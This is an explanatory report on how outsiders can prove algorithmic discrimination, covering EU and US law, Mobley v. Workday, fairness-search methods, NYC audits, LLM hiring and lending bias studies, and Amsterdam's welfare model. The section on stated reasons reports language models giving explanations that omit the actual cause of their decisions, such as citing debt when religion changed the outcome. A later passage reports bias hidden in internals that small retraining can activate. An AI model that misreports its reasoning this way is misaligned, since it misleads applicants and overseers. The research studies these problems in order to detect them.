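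European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data that these figures often require, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and hiring, use this data to look for bias. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 added Article 4a, which extends the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. A lender that bought its model from a vendor can now use sensitive data to check the model for bias. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the lender may do so only if using the data is strictly necessary. It must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data, and then limit access to the sensitive data and delete it promptly.

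Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages and in some cases when lenders are testing their own compliance. Otherwise, lenders have to guess applicants' race from their surnames and addresses.

Article 4a permits European lenders to look for bias but does not oblige them to. The obligation comes from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require providers to examine their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. The same amendments postponed those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick adds that systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If retraining counted as a substantial modification, a lender with an older model would have a reason not to retrain it, even after noticing that the gap between groups had grown.

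## Can an outsider prove that a deployed system is unfair?

A manager who rejects a job applicant because of race can give another reason, and may sincerely believe it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that discrimination by a model is easier to detect than discrimination by a person. An investigator can rerun a model on the same application with one fact changed, or on 10,000 applications, without understanding how it works. The investigator can also examine its builders' choices, including the outcome it predicts, the features it uses and the records it learned from.

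The argument rests on four premises:

1. The operator has kept the training data, the objective and every version of the model.
2. Outsiders can examine these and experiment with them.
3. The records show which group each person belongs to.
4. Investigators can separate the model's effect from that of the people who use it.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want regulation to ensure the record-keeping and access. The other two premises are easier to overlook but have caused as much trouble in court.

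### Do operators have the records?

Good records can clear an operator accused of discrimination. In 2021 a New York regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card's algorithm discriminated against women. For each person who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as missed payments. A statistical analysis of its lending also found no unlawful discrimination. It would have been hard to settle the matter as well by interviewing loan officers.

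The Apple Card case is one of 15 American enforcement actions that Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) examined in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*. They find that companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they documented their systems badly or because they are withholding it. They say investigators need, among other tools, a way to reconstruct old versions of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs. This need suggests that operators don't reliably keep each version.

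An outsider's access to data depends heavily on the industry. American mortgage lenders have to report data on the applications they receive, so people suing Navy Federal Credit Union for alleged racial discrimination could cite a regulator's research on that data in their complaint. Someone refused a job has no comparable public record.

Data on group membership is often missing. When customers accused the insurer Allstate of charging minorities too much, it had no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the people the settlement might cover. Investigators can guess race from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses tend to make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an investigator guesses correctly for 80% of each group in the running example, and the mistakes are unrelated to who got a loan. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their approval rate is 0.8 ×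 56% + 0.2 × 38% = 52.4%, and the rate for those labelled B is 41.6%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 11, and the approval ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.79, almost enough to satisfy the four-fifths guideline.

At least six of the 15 actions ended in settlements, which can bring money and changes to a system but usually don't establish whether the system discriminated.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about hiring software tests all four premises. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

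Mobley never applied for a job at Workday, so the court had to decide whether he could sue the vendor. He argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court let that claim go ahead, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The court reasoned that, if his allegations are true, employers had delegated rejecting applicants, a traditional part of hiring, to the software. Without a claim against the vendor, Mobley would face the problem of "many hands". He would have to sue the employers one by one, and each could point to only a few rejected applications.

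Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but the disparate impact claim remains. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI reproduces existing biases because Workday trains it on information about employers' current staff. Workday disputes this, denies wrongdoing and says its customers control whom they reject.

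In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that whether the system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for everyone, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. The order's only effect was that the court would notify people who might want to join. It did not find discrimination, and at this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) adds that the federal employment agency had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted.

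The 2026 rulings were also about which claims could proceed. On 6 March Lin held that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, but dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, HR Dive reported. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order had changed little. By late April the two sides were disputing whether Workday could appeal the age ruling immediately (Mealey's, *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal*, 2026). In June Lin refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026), including disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026).

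The dispute over evidence is more revealing. The plaintiffs must show that the software caused a significant disparity. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

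- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- For most of the 15,000, nothing shows that the software ever scored them.
- Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each employer switches them on and configures them.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

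These are a defendant's arguments, and no court has ruled on them. But if the description of the data is right, the plaintiffs have a serious problem measuring any disparity. The 15,000 people who joined know their own ages, but they are all over 40, and the plaintiffs need to compare them with younger applicants.

Workday's comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so they will report rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the software discriminates. A better test would follow employers that switched a feature on. Suppose one employer interviewed 20% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones before the switch, and 20% and 12% after it. If nothing else changed, the feature probably widened the gap from four points to eight. To run this test, the plaintiffs would need applicants' ages, the dates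 each employer changed its settings and a log of whom the software scored.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants may have to sue individually, and one person's rejections are too few to reveal a pattern. Meanwhile, some states are making it harder for employers to blame the software. Since October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

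### When has a company searched hard enough?

If a company can justify a disparity, the people suing need to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Retraining the model with a different random seed may be enough to produce one, since equally accurate models can have different gaps between groups.

It is hard to know when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. Ben Laufer and colleagues have shown that finding the least discriminatory one is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. If a company trains 100 models, a critic can always object that the 101st might have been fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for answering that objection.

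The company first decides how accurate a model has to be. It then repeats the same randomised training procedure, discards models that fall short and keeps the one with the smallest gap in approval rates. It may stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of training a model ÷ value of a one-point reduction

The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The company knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. A gap can't fall below zero, so the improvement is at most the current gap. As for the chance, a long search that rarely beats its own record suggests that better models are rare. After t models (t > 1), the chance that the next one is better is at most

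1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the accepted risk that the ceiling is wrong. With δ at 5% and a best gap of 10 points, the formula gives these figures.

| Models trained | Chance that the next is better, at most | Expected reduction, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1 points |

The 5% risk covers the whole search, so the company can look at its results after every model and stop whenever it likes. Allowing this makes the guarantee cautious. After 60 models, the next has on average only about a 1 in 61 chance of setting a record. If the company can assume that fairer models are at least as rare as less fair ones, the numbers in the last column halve.

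A real company also measures each gap on limited test data, so its best model probably looks better than it is. The proof assumes that luck accounts for at least as much of the best model's apparent advantage later in the search as earlier.

Hays and colleagues tried the rule on three public datasets, covering incomes in an older American census, employment in Alabama in 2018 and mortgages in New York in 2017. They measured the gap between white people and everyone else. For each dataset and each of three common types of model, they drew 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models, then repeated this 45 times. The largest and smallest gaps were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy in almost every case varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point on average. Under the rule, the company would typically have to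 train tens of models more than necessary, and even more on the mortgage data.

The 20-point spread is encouraging for people looking for fairer models, but it compares the extremes among thousands of models, so a search of 60 models would find only part of it. Models also vary more when they are trained on small samples. A commercial lender may train on millions of records, so Hays and colleagues expect it to gain less from retraining. Their own models cost about $0.00004 each to train, or about four cents for 1,000, but a large model would cost far more.

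The rule also covers only the training procedure the company chose. A lender could pick one that produces nearly identical models, stop after a few dozen and truthfully certify that training more would gain little. A claimant might answer that the lender should have dropped a feature such as an applicant's college default rate, or collected rent receipts. Hays and colleagues accept that retraining is only one part of a reasonable search. Their method is still useful to a court because it shows how much the company values reducing the gap. If another model costs $100 and might reduce the gap by a point, a company that stops there can justify its decision only by valuing that point at $100 or less.

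### Proving that a better model exists

People suing an employer usually have neither the company's data nor its computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for them to show that a better model exists without building it. Claimants would estimate the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy that models of the same size as the company's can achieve, then show that the company's model falls short of them.

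Tracing that frontier directly would mean training many large models, so Cen and colleagues derive a formula for it. They measure inaccuracy by cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty that is higher when a model is confidently wrong. They measure unfairness by the gap in approval rates. In their formula, a larger model or more data shifts the frontier down without changing its shape. A claimant can therefore learn the shape from small models and calculate the shift.

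Suppose a lender's model has a million adjustable numbers, a loss of 0.42 and an approval gap of 18 points. A claimant trains small models with a penalty for unequal approval rates and records the lowest loss she can reach with a gap of 10 points.

| Size of model | Lowest loss with a 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 (trained) |
| 10,000 | 0.410 (trained) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.401 (predicted) |

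The prediction assumes that the loss is a fixed 0.4 plus a part that shrinks tenfold whenever the model grows a hundredfold. That part is 0.1 for the smallest model, 0.01 for the next and 0.001 for one as large as the lender's. If the prediction is right, the lender could have had a model both fairer and more accurate than its own.

The full formula has seven unknown constants, so in principle a claimant could fit it with seven small models. The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and the approximate size of the model and its training set. The company could keep the model itself secret. Cen and colleagues consider this a modest request compared with requests in past cases, where judges and defendants have been reluctant to share models and data.

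The evidence that the method works is limited so far. Cen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data for 10,000 people, with 20 features each. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of data, and they used 300 training runs for each size rather than seven in total. The fitted curves followed the real frontiers closely but not exactly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

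A company's lawyers would attack that last point. Cen and colleagues call their method cautious, because a claimant's own models will rarely be the best possible and the formula gives an upper limit on the loss. But they also suggest that a claimant might choose a curve entirely below her observed results, which assumes better models than any she has trained. Two experts could fit different curves to the same results and disagree about whether the lender had an alternative. Cen and colleagues don't know how courts would treat such evidence. Its most realistic use may be to persuade a judge to let the claimant see more of the company's data.

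### New York City's published audits

A legislature can instead make companies produce the evidence. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths guideline, for sex, for race and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.68 and keep using the tool. The required audits also leave out age, so they would not supply the evidence that the Workday plaintiffs lack.

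In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that says its recruiters make the real decisions doesn't have to publish an audit.

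The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that it was ineffective. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Job applicants who never learn that software screened them have no reason to complain. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but they deter nobody if the city doesn't find the violations.

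### How much access is enough?

An auditor with query access can only send a model inputs and read its answers. One with full access can also inspect the model itself, its training data, its design records and its past decisions. A third option is a cryptographic proof, which lets the operator prove a fact about the model without revealing the model.

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What may stay hidden |
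|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the model treats test applications | Gaps among real applicants, faults in the training data |
| Full access | Gaps among real applicants, faults in the data, fairer alternatives | Outcomes and group membership that nobody recorded |
| Cryptographic proof | A stated property of a secret model on stated data | Everything the statement leaves out |

Queries can be enough when the discrimination is crude. Recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the federal employment agency's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later birth date but otherwise identical details and got an interview. The case ended in a settlement.

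The same test would not work on a lender whose model ignores group membership. An auditor could change every applicant's group without changing any decision, even though the groups' approval rates differ by 18 percentage points. To find that gap, the auditor has to send applications that resemble the real ones. With 1,000 realistic applications from each group, the estimate would usually be within about four percentage points of the true gap, but an outsider may not know what realistic applications look like. The operator might also recognise the test and use a different model to respond to it. The operator's explanations don't solve this problem, because they can misrepresent the model.

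Full access lets an auditor use the real applications, retrain the model and check whether the label it predicts measures the right thing. Outside analysts could do some of this with Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model. Operators resist full access because it exposes trade secrets and personal data. A court can limit who sees the material, as the Court of Justice of the European Union requires in disputes over credit scores. In private audits, the operator usually decides who gets access and can choose an auditor who depends on it for future work.

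A cryptographic proof is meant for cases where the parties can't agree on access. For the lender it might work like this:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing its weights.
2. A regulator supplies a set of test applications.
3. The lender runs the model and publishes the approval rates with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that the committed model produced those rates but reveals nothing else.
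4. Each real applicant receives a similar proof that her decision came from the same model.

The last step stops the lender from showing the regulator a fair model and using a different one. In 2024 Chhavi Yadav and colleagues built FairProof, a system that produces such proofs for small neural networks. It certifies to individual customers how the model treats people like them. Producing the proofs takes much more computation than running the model, so the method is harder to apply to large models.

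Commitments could also make a search for fairer models more credible. A lender might train 1,000 models and report only the 60 that support its case. If the lender had to commit to its random seeds and training procedure beforehand, an auditor could check whether the lender reported every result.

But a proof is only as informative as the statement it proves. If the lender chooses the test applications, it could prove equal approval rates on applications that look nothing like its customers'. And if some of group B's repayments went unrecorded, a valid proof could show equal true positive rates in the recorded data when the real rates differ.

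## Do these methods work for language models?

The fairness criteria described so far suit models that predict one thing, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions. A lender can give it an application, a covering letter and a lending policy, and ask whether to approve the loan. Other people can use the same model for unrelated tasks, such as editing an email.

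The invented lender's model learned from past borrowers labelled repaid or defaulted, but a language model has no such labels. If it scores an applicant 70 out of 100, the score can't be read as a 70% chance until somebody compares such scores with outcomes. The lender also can't remove race or sex by deleting a column, because a letter can reveal either through a name, a college or a hobby.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

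*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair by any of the standard criteria. Unawareness fails because the training text is full of clues to people's sex, origin and religion, and removing them would damage the text. For example, a sentence might explain that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" hides her origin, but also removes the hint that she went to Brazil.

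Different uses also require different information. A lender shouldn't consider whether an applicant is pregnant, but a doctor must consider whether a patient is. If a developer removed every characteristic that is off limits in some use, the model would lack information needed for most tasks. Anthis and colleagues also cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might serve.

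Fairness can also disappear when a company combines models. Suppose two screening tools each approve half of group A and half of group B, and applicants need both approvals. If both tools approve the same people in A, but their decisions about people in B are statistically independent, half of A receives both approvals and only a quarter of B does.

These are good reasons to distrust a developer who calls a model fair in general, but "impossible" is too strong. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and they recommend testing models in specific contexts. A lender doesn't need a model that is also fair when a doctor uses it, and for one defined decision most of the criteria become usable again.

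| Criterion | Can a lender test it for one defined decision? |
|---|---|
| Unawareness | No, because free text reveals group membership |
| Demographic parity | Yes, from its decisions and applicants' groups |
| Equalized odds and equal precision | Yes, but some outcomes will be missing, as with any lending model |
| Calibration within groups | Only after using past outcomes to turn scores into probabilities |
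| Individual fairness | Only with an agreed measure of how similar two applications are |
| Counterfactual fairness | Only with a causal model of what group membership affects |

The results apply to the whole setup the lender tested, including the instructions and the answer format. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model compared two CVs, its choice depended partly on which came first.

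*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) works around the missing label by generating pairs of CVs for which the right answer is known. It can then test both whether a model picks the better candidate and whether the model treats equally qualified candidates alike.

### Changing only the name

Most researchers adapt Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, which compared employers' responses to CVs with Black-sounding and white-sounding names. A gap in results between the names is strong evidence that the name, or something it suggests, changed the decision. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that a model is fair, because a model that ignores names could still reject more women by penalising career breaks.

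*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on real American job postings, using 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points, although two of those results could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

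These models saw short profiles and answered in one word. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that more realistic instructions could bring a bias back. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models from the Gemma and Mistral families on real CVs from IT workers. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt gave little other context, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

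Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, location and a description of its company culture to the prompt. The three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over the four anti-discrimination instructions that Karvonen and Marks tried, and 15 with some individual instructions. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting Meta's remarks about diversity made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned with an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

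The newest models seem to show less name bias. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs for 11 jobs. Neither names nor explicit statements of sex, ethnicity or origin had a statistically significant effect on scores or ranks. Roy and colleagues also found little or no name bias in four models, including for Indian surnames associated with caste.

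But the GPT-6 models also gave different answers when run again on the same CVs. On average, a run left out 30% of the people on Luna's usual shortlist and 18% of those on Sol's. Noise this large can hide a small bias. It also gives rejected candidates of any race reason to complain that the decision was arbitrary. The models weren't especially good at the task either. On a separate dataset, Luna scored a suitable application above an unsuitable one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

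### Why do the studies disagree about who benefits?

One reason is how developers train the models. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had models choose between two candidates whose CVs stated their sex, their race and whether they had a disability. The 20 models trained to follow instructions picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but picked disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In earlier experiments, human employers had penalised Black applicants, and had penalised disabled applicants much more heavily than the models did.

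Wang and colleagues also compared ten of these models with versions from before this training. The training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disability two and a half times as large. In the one model family with fully public training data, examples that promoted equality dealt with disability less often than with race or sex, which may explain the difference.

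"Amplifies" needs context, because the untrained models barely responded to qualifications either. Training multiplied the weight on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to that weight, the penalty for disability shrank, while the advantages for women and Black candidates grew.

The result also depends on what the model is asked. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. All five models gave estimates 1% to 3% higher for men, whether they played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Part of this gap came from wording, since the male versions of the CVs used adjectives like "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives like "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter. A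 salary estimate may partly be a guess about what employers pay, so a model could favour women for interviews and still expect them to earn less.

Finally, the groups differ from country to country. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names but included languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested ethnicity and sex. The models tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest and Malay and Indian women lowest. Some activities, such as a robotics club, might also suggest relevant skills, but when only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models checked.

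Employers therefore can't assume that a model favours or disfavours the same people everywhere. They have to test it with their own instructions and on the kind of applicants they get.

### When the stated reasons leave out the cause

A language model can give a fluent explanation for every refusal rather than a bare score, but the explanation may not reveal bias. Where Karvonen and Marks found significant bias, they searched the models' written reasoning and found no mention of race or sex. They looked most closely at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and found no acknowledgement of the change in its reasoning.

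Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. Their software proposes features that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone, and writes two versions of each application. It reports a feature if changing it significantly shifts a model's decisions but the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of cases where the decision flips.

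Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision flipped.

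The refused applicant in this pair would think she had lost the loan because of her debts. If she checked the figure, she would find it correct, and she couldn't learn from the explanation that the same debts had been acceptable in an otherwise identical application. Even a legal right to reasons doesn't help her if the lender simply forwards the model's explanation.

Some models disclose more than others. One race-related feature was mentioned in 6% of GPT-4.1's responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. But mentioning a feature doesn't prove that the model used it, since Grok's responses sometimes noted an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. Roy and colleagues also found that models' decisions often didn't match their stated justifications.

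A lender can test a language model's explanation by rerunning the application with one detail changed. If the stated reason is debt, the lender can lower the debt and see whether the decision changes. It can then change the name or religion instead, to see whether either affects the decision. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the lender would need to repeat each test several times.

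### Which remedies work?

| Remedy | Measured effect on bias | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to discriminate | Works in simple tests, often fails in realistic ones | The instruction, but not whether the model followed it |
| Asking for reasons | No reliable reduction | A text that may omit the real cause |
| Removing names | Models still infer ethnicity and sex | Which details the operator removed |
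| Further training | Changes both the size and the direction of bias | Little, unless the developer publishes its data |
| Editing the model's internal activity | Gaps usually under 1 point, always under 2.5 | The edit, if they have the model's weights |
| Extracting facts for a fixed formula | No significant name effects in GPT-6 models, but no comparison with direct scoring | Every extracted fact and its weight |

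Instructions are popular partly because employers have few alternatives. As *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out, retraining a model or editing its internal activity requires its weights, which the makers of models like Claude and Gemini don't release. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither adding a statement encouraging diversity nor asking for reasons consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking for reasons slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model.

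Removing names does little if the rest of the CV reveals the same information. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, one model identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the candidates' languages alone. Karvonen and Marks found that some models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network of a historically Black college.

Training can produce equal results without removing what caused the bias. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave three models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed in racially associated names. Approval rates were equal, but the models' internal activity still distinguished the groups. By amplifying this difference and feeding it back into the middle of a model, they could reverse almost all decisions of certain kinds. This doesn't show that the models discriminate in ordinary use, but retraining fewer than 6,000 numbers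 in a single layer made one of them consistently biased, so a lender should retest a model after even a small change to it.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that a model built specifically for hiring did well on accuracy and fairness, but its authors were evaluating their own model.

Karvonen and Marks's internal edit had the best measured effect. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The edit works like this:

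1. Run the model on texts about people of two races, and average the points for each group.
2. Find the direction u that leads from one average to the other, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies.
3. Find b, the position halfway between the two averages along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move each point v to that halfway position and leave everything else unchanged:

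v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the averages lie at 2 and 4, for example, b is 3, and the edit moves every applicant to 3, including one at 3.8. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex. They found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs, including those that revealed race only through the applicant's college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Anthis and colleagues object that erasing a characteristic ruins a model for other uses. This matters less here, because a lender can edit the copy it uses for loans and leave other copies unchanged.

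The edit covers only race and sex, however, and it doesn't tell a refused applicant why she was refused. For that, using the model only to extract facts is more promising. Ul Haq and colleagues' models answered seven questions about each CV, and a fixed formula turned the answers into a score. An invented applicant might get these results:

| Question | Model's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Required skills | 3 out of 4 | 22.5 of 30 |
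| Relevant experience | 2 out of 4 | 12.5 of 25 |
| Seniority | 2 out of 3 | 10 of 15 |
| Field of work | 3 out of 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Preferred skills | 0 out of 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Education | 3 out of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Evidence of similar work | 3 out of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| **Total** | | **65 of 100** |

Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. A 2 for experience means the applicant has done a few of the job's duties professionally. If her CV shows she has done most of them, she can point to the relevant line, and correcting the answer to 3 raises her score to 71.25. Because a formula outside the model calculates the score from the model's answers, those answers fully determine the score, although they can be biased or wrong. They also vary, as shown by the unstable GPT-6 shortlists, which this procedure produced. An employer could ask each question several times and send the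 CV to a person when the answers disagree.

The employer still has to justify the weights, such as counting experience five times as much as education. If the employer learned the weights from past employees' records, it would again have an ordinary predictive system with a defined label. It could then use the earlier methods to measure and correct gaps between groups, but it would face the same conflicts between fairness criteria.

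## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair and open welfare model?

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications, in 2019. That year the Dutch public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

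The childcare model was unaccountable as well as unfair. Çapkurt (2025) writes in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that it could select people by nationality, and that the officials who checked high-risk claims didn't know why the model had picked them. Some said they may have searched harder for evidence to confirm the score. The accounting firm PwC later tried to trace how the scores had affected individual parents, but couldn't because the surviving records were too poor.

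In Rotterdam, a model for finding welfare fraud was biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. The city told Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's officials knew about these cases and set out to do better.

### The design

When someone in Amsterdam applied for welfare, a caseworker looked for irregularities and could send the file to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up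 to 125 people out of debt collection.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see how much each one affected the score. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for further checks.

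Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model could therefore learn any bias in the caseworkers' judgments. The training data also differed from the population the model would score. More than half the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

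Employees, rather than the model, decided who got welfare. One employee first went through a checklist of six questions, including whether the three most important data points clearly suggested a problem. If the case still looked suspicious, an enforcement specialist investigated, and another employee made the final decision. Çapkurt thinks the staff's discretion probably meant that the European ban on purely automated decisions didn't apply to the model, although it had applied to SCHUFA's credit scores.

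### Which group did the first model treat worse?

A false positive here is a person the model flags whose application didn't warrant investigation. The city decided to equalize the false positive share across groups, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear the same burden of them.

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-investigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

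| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

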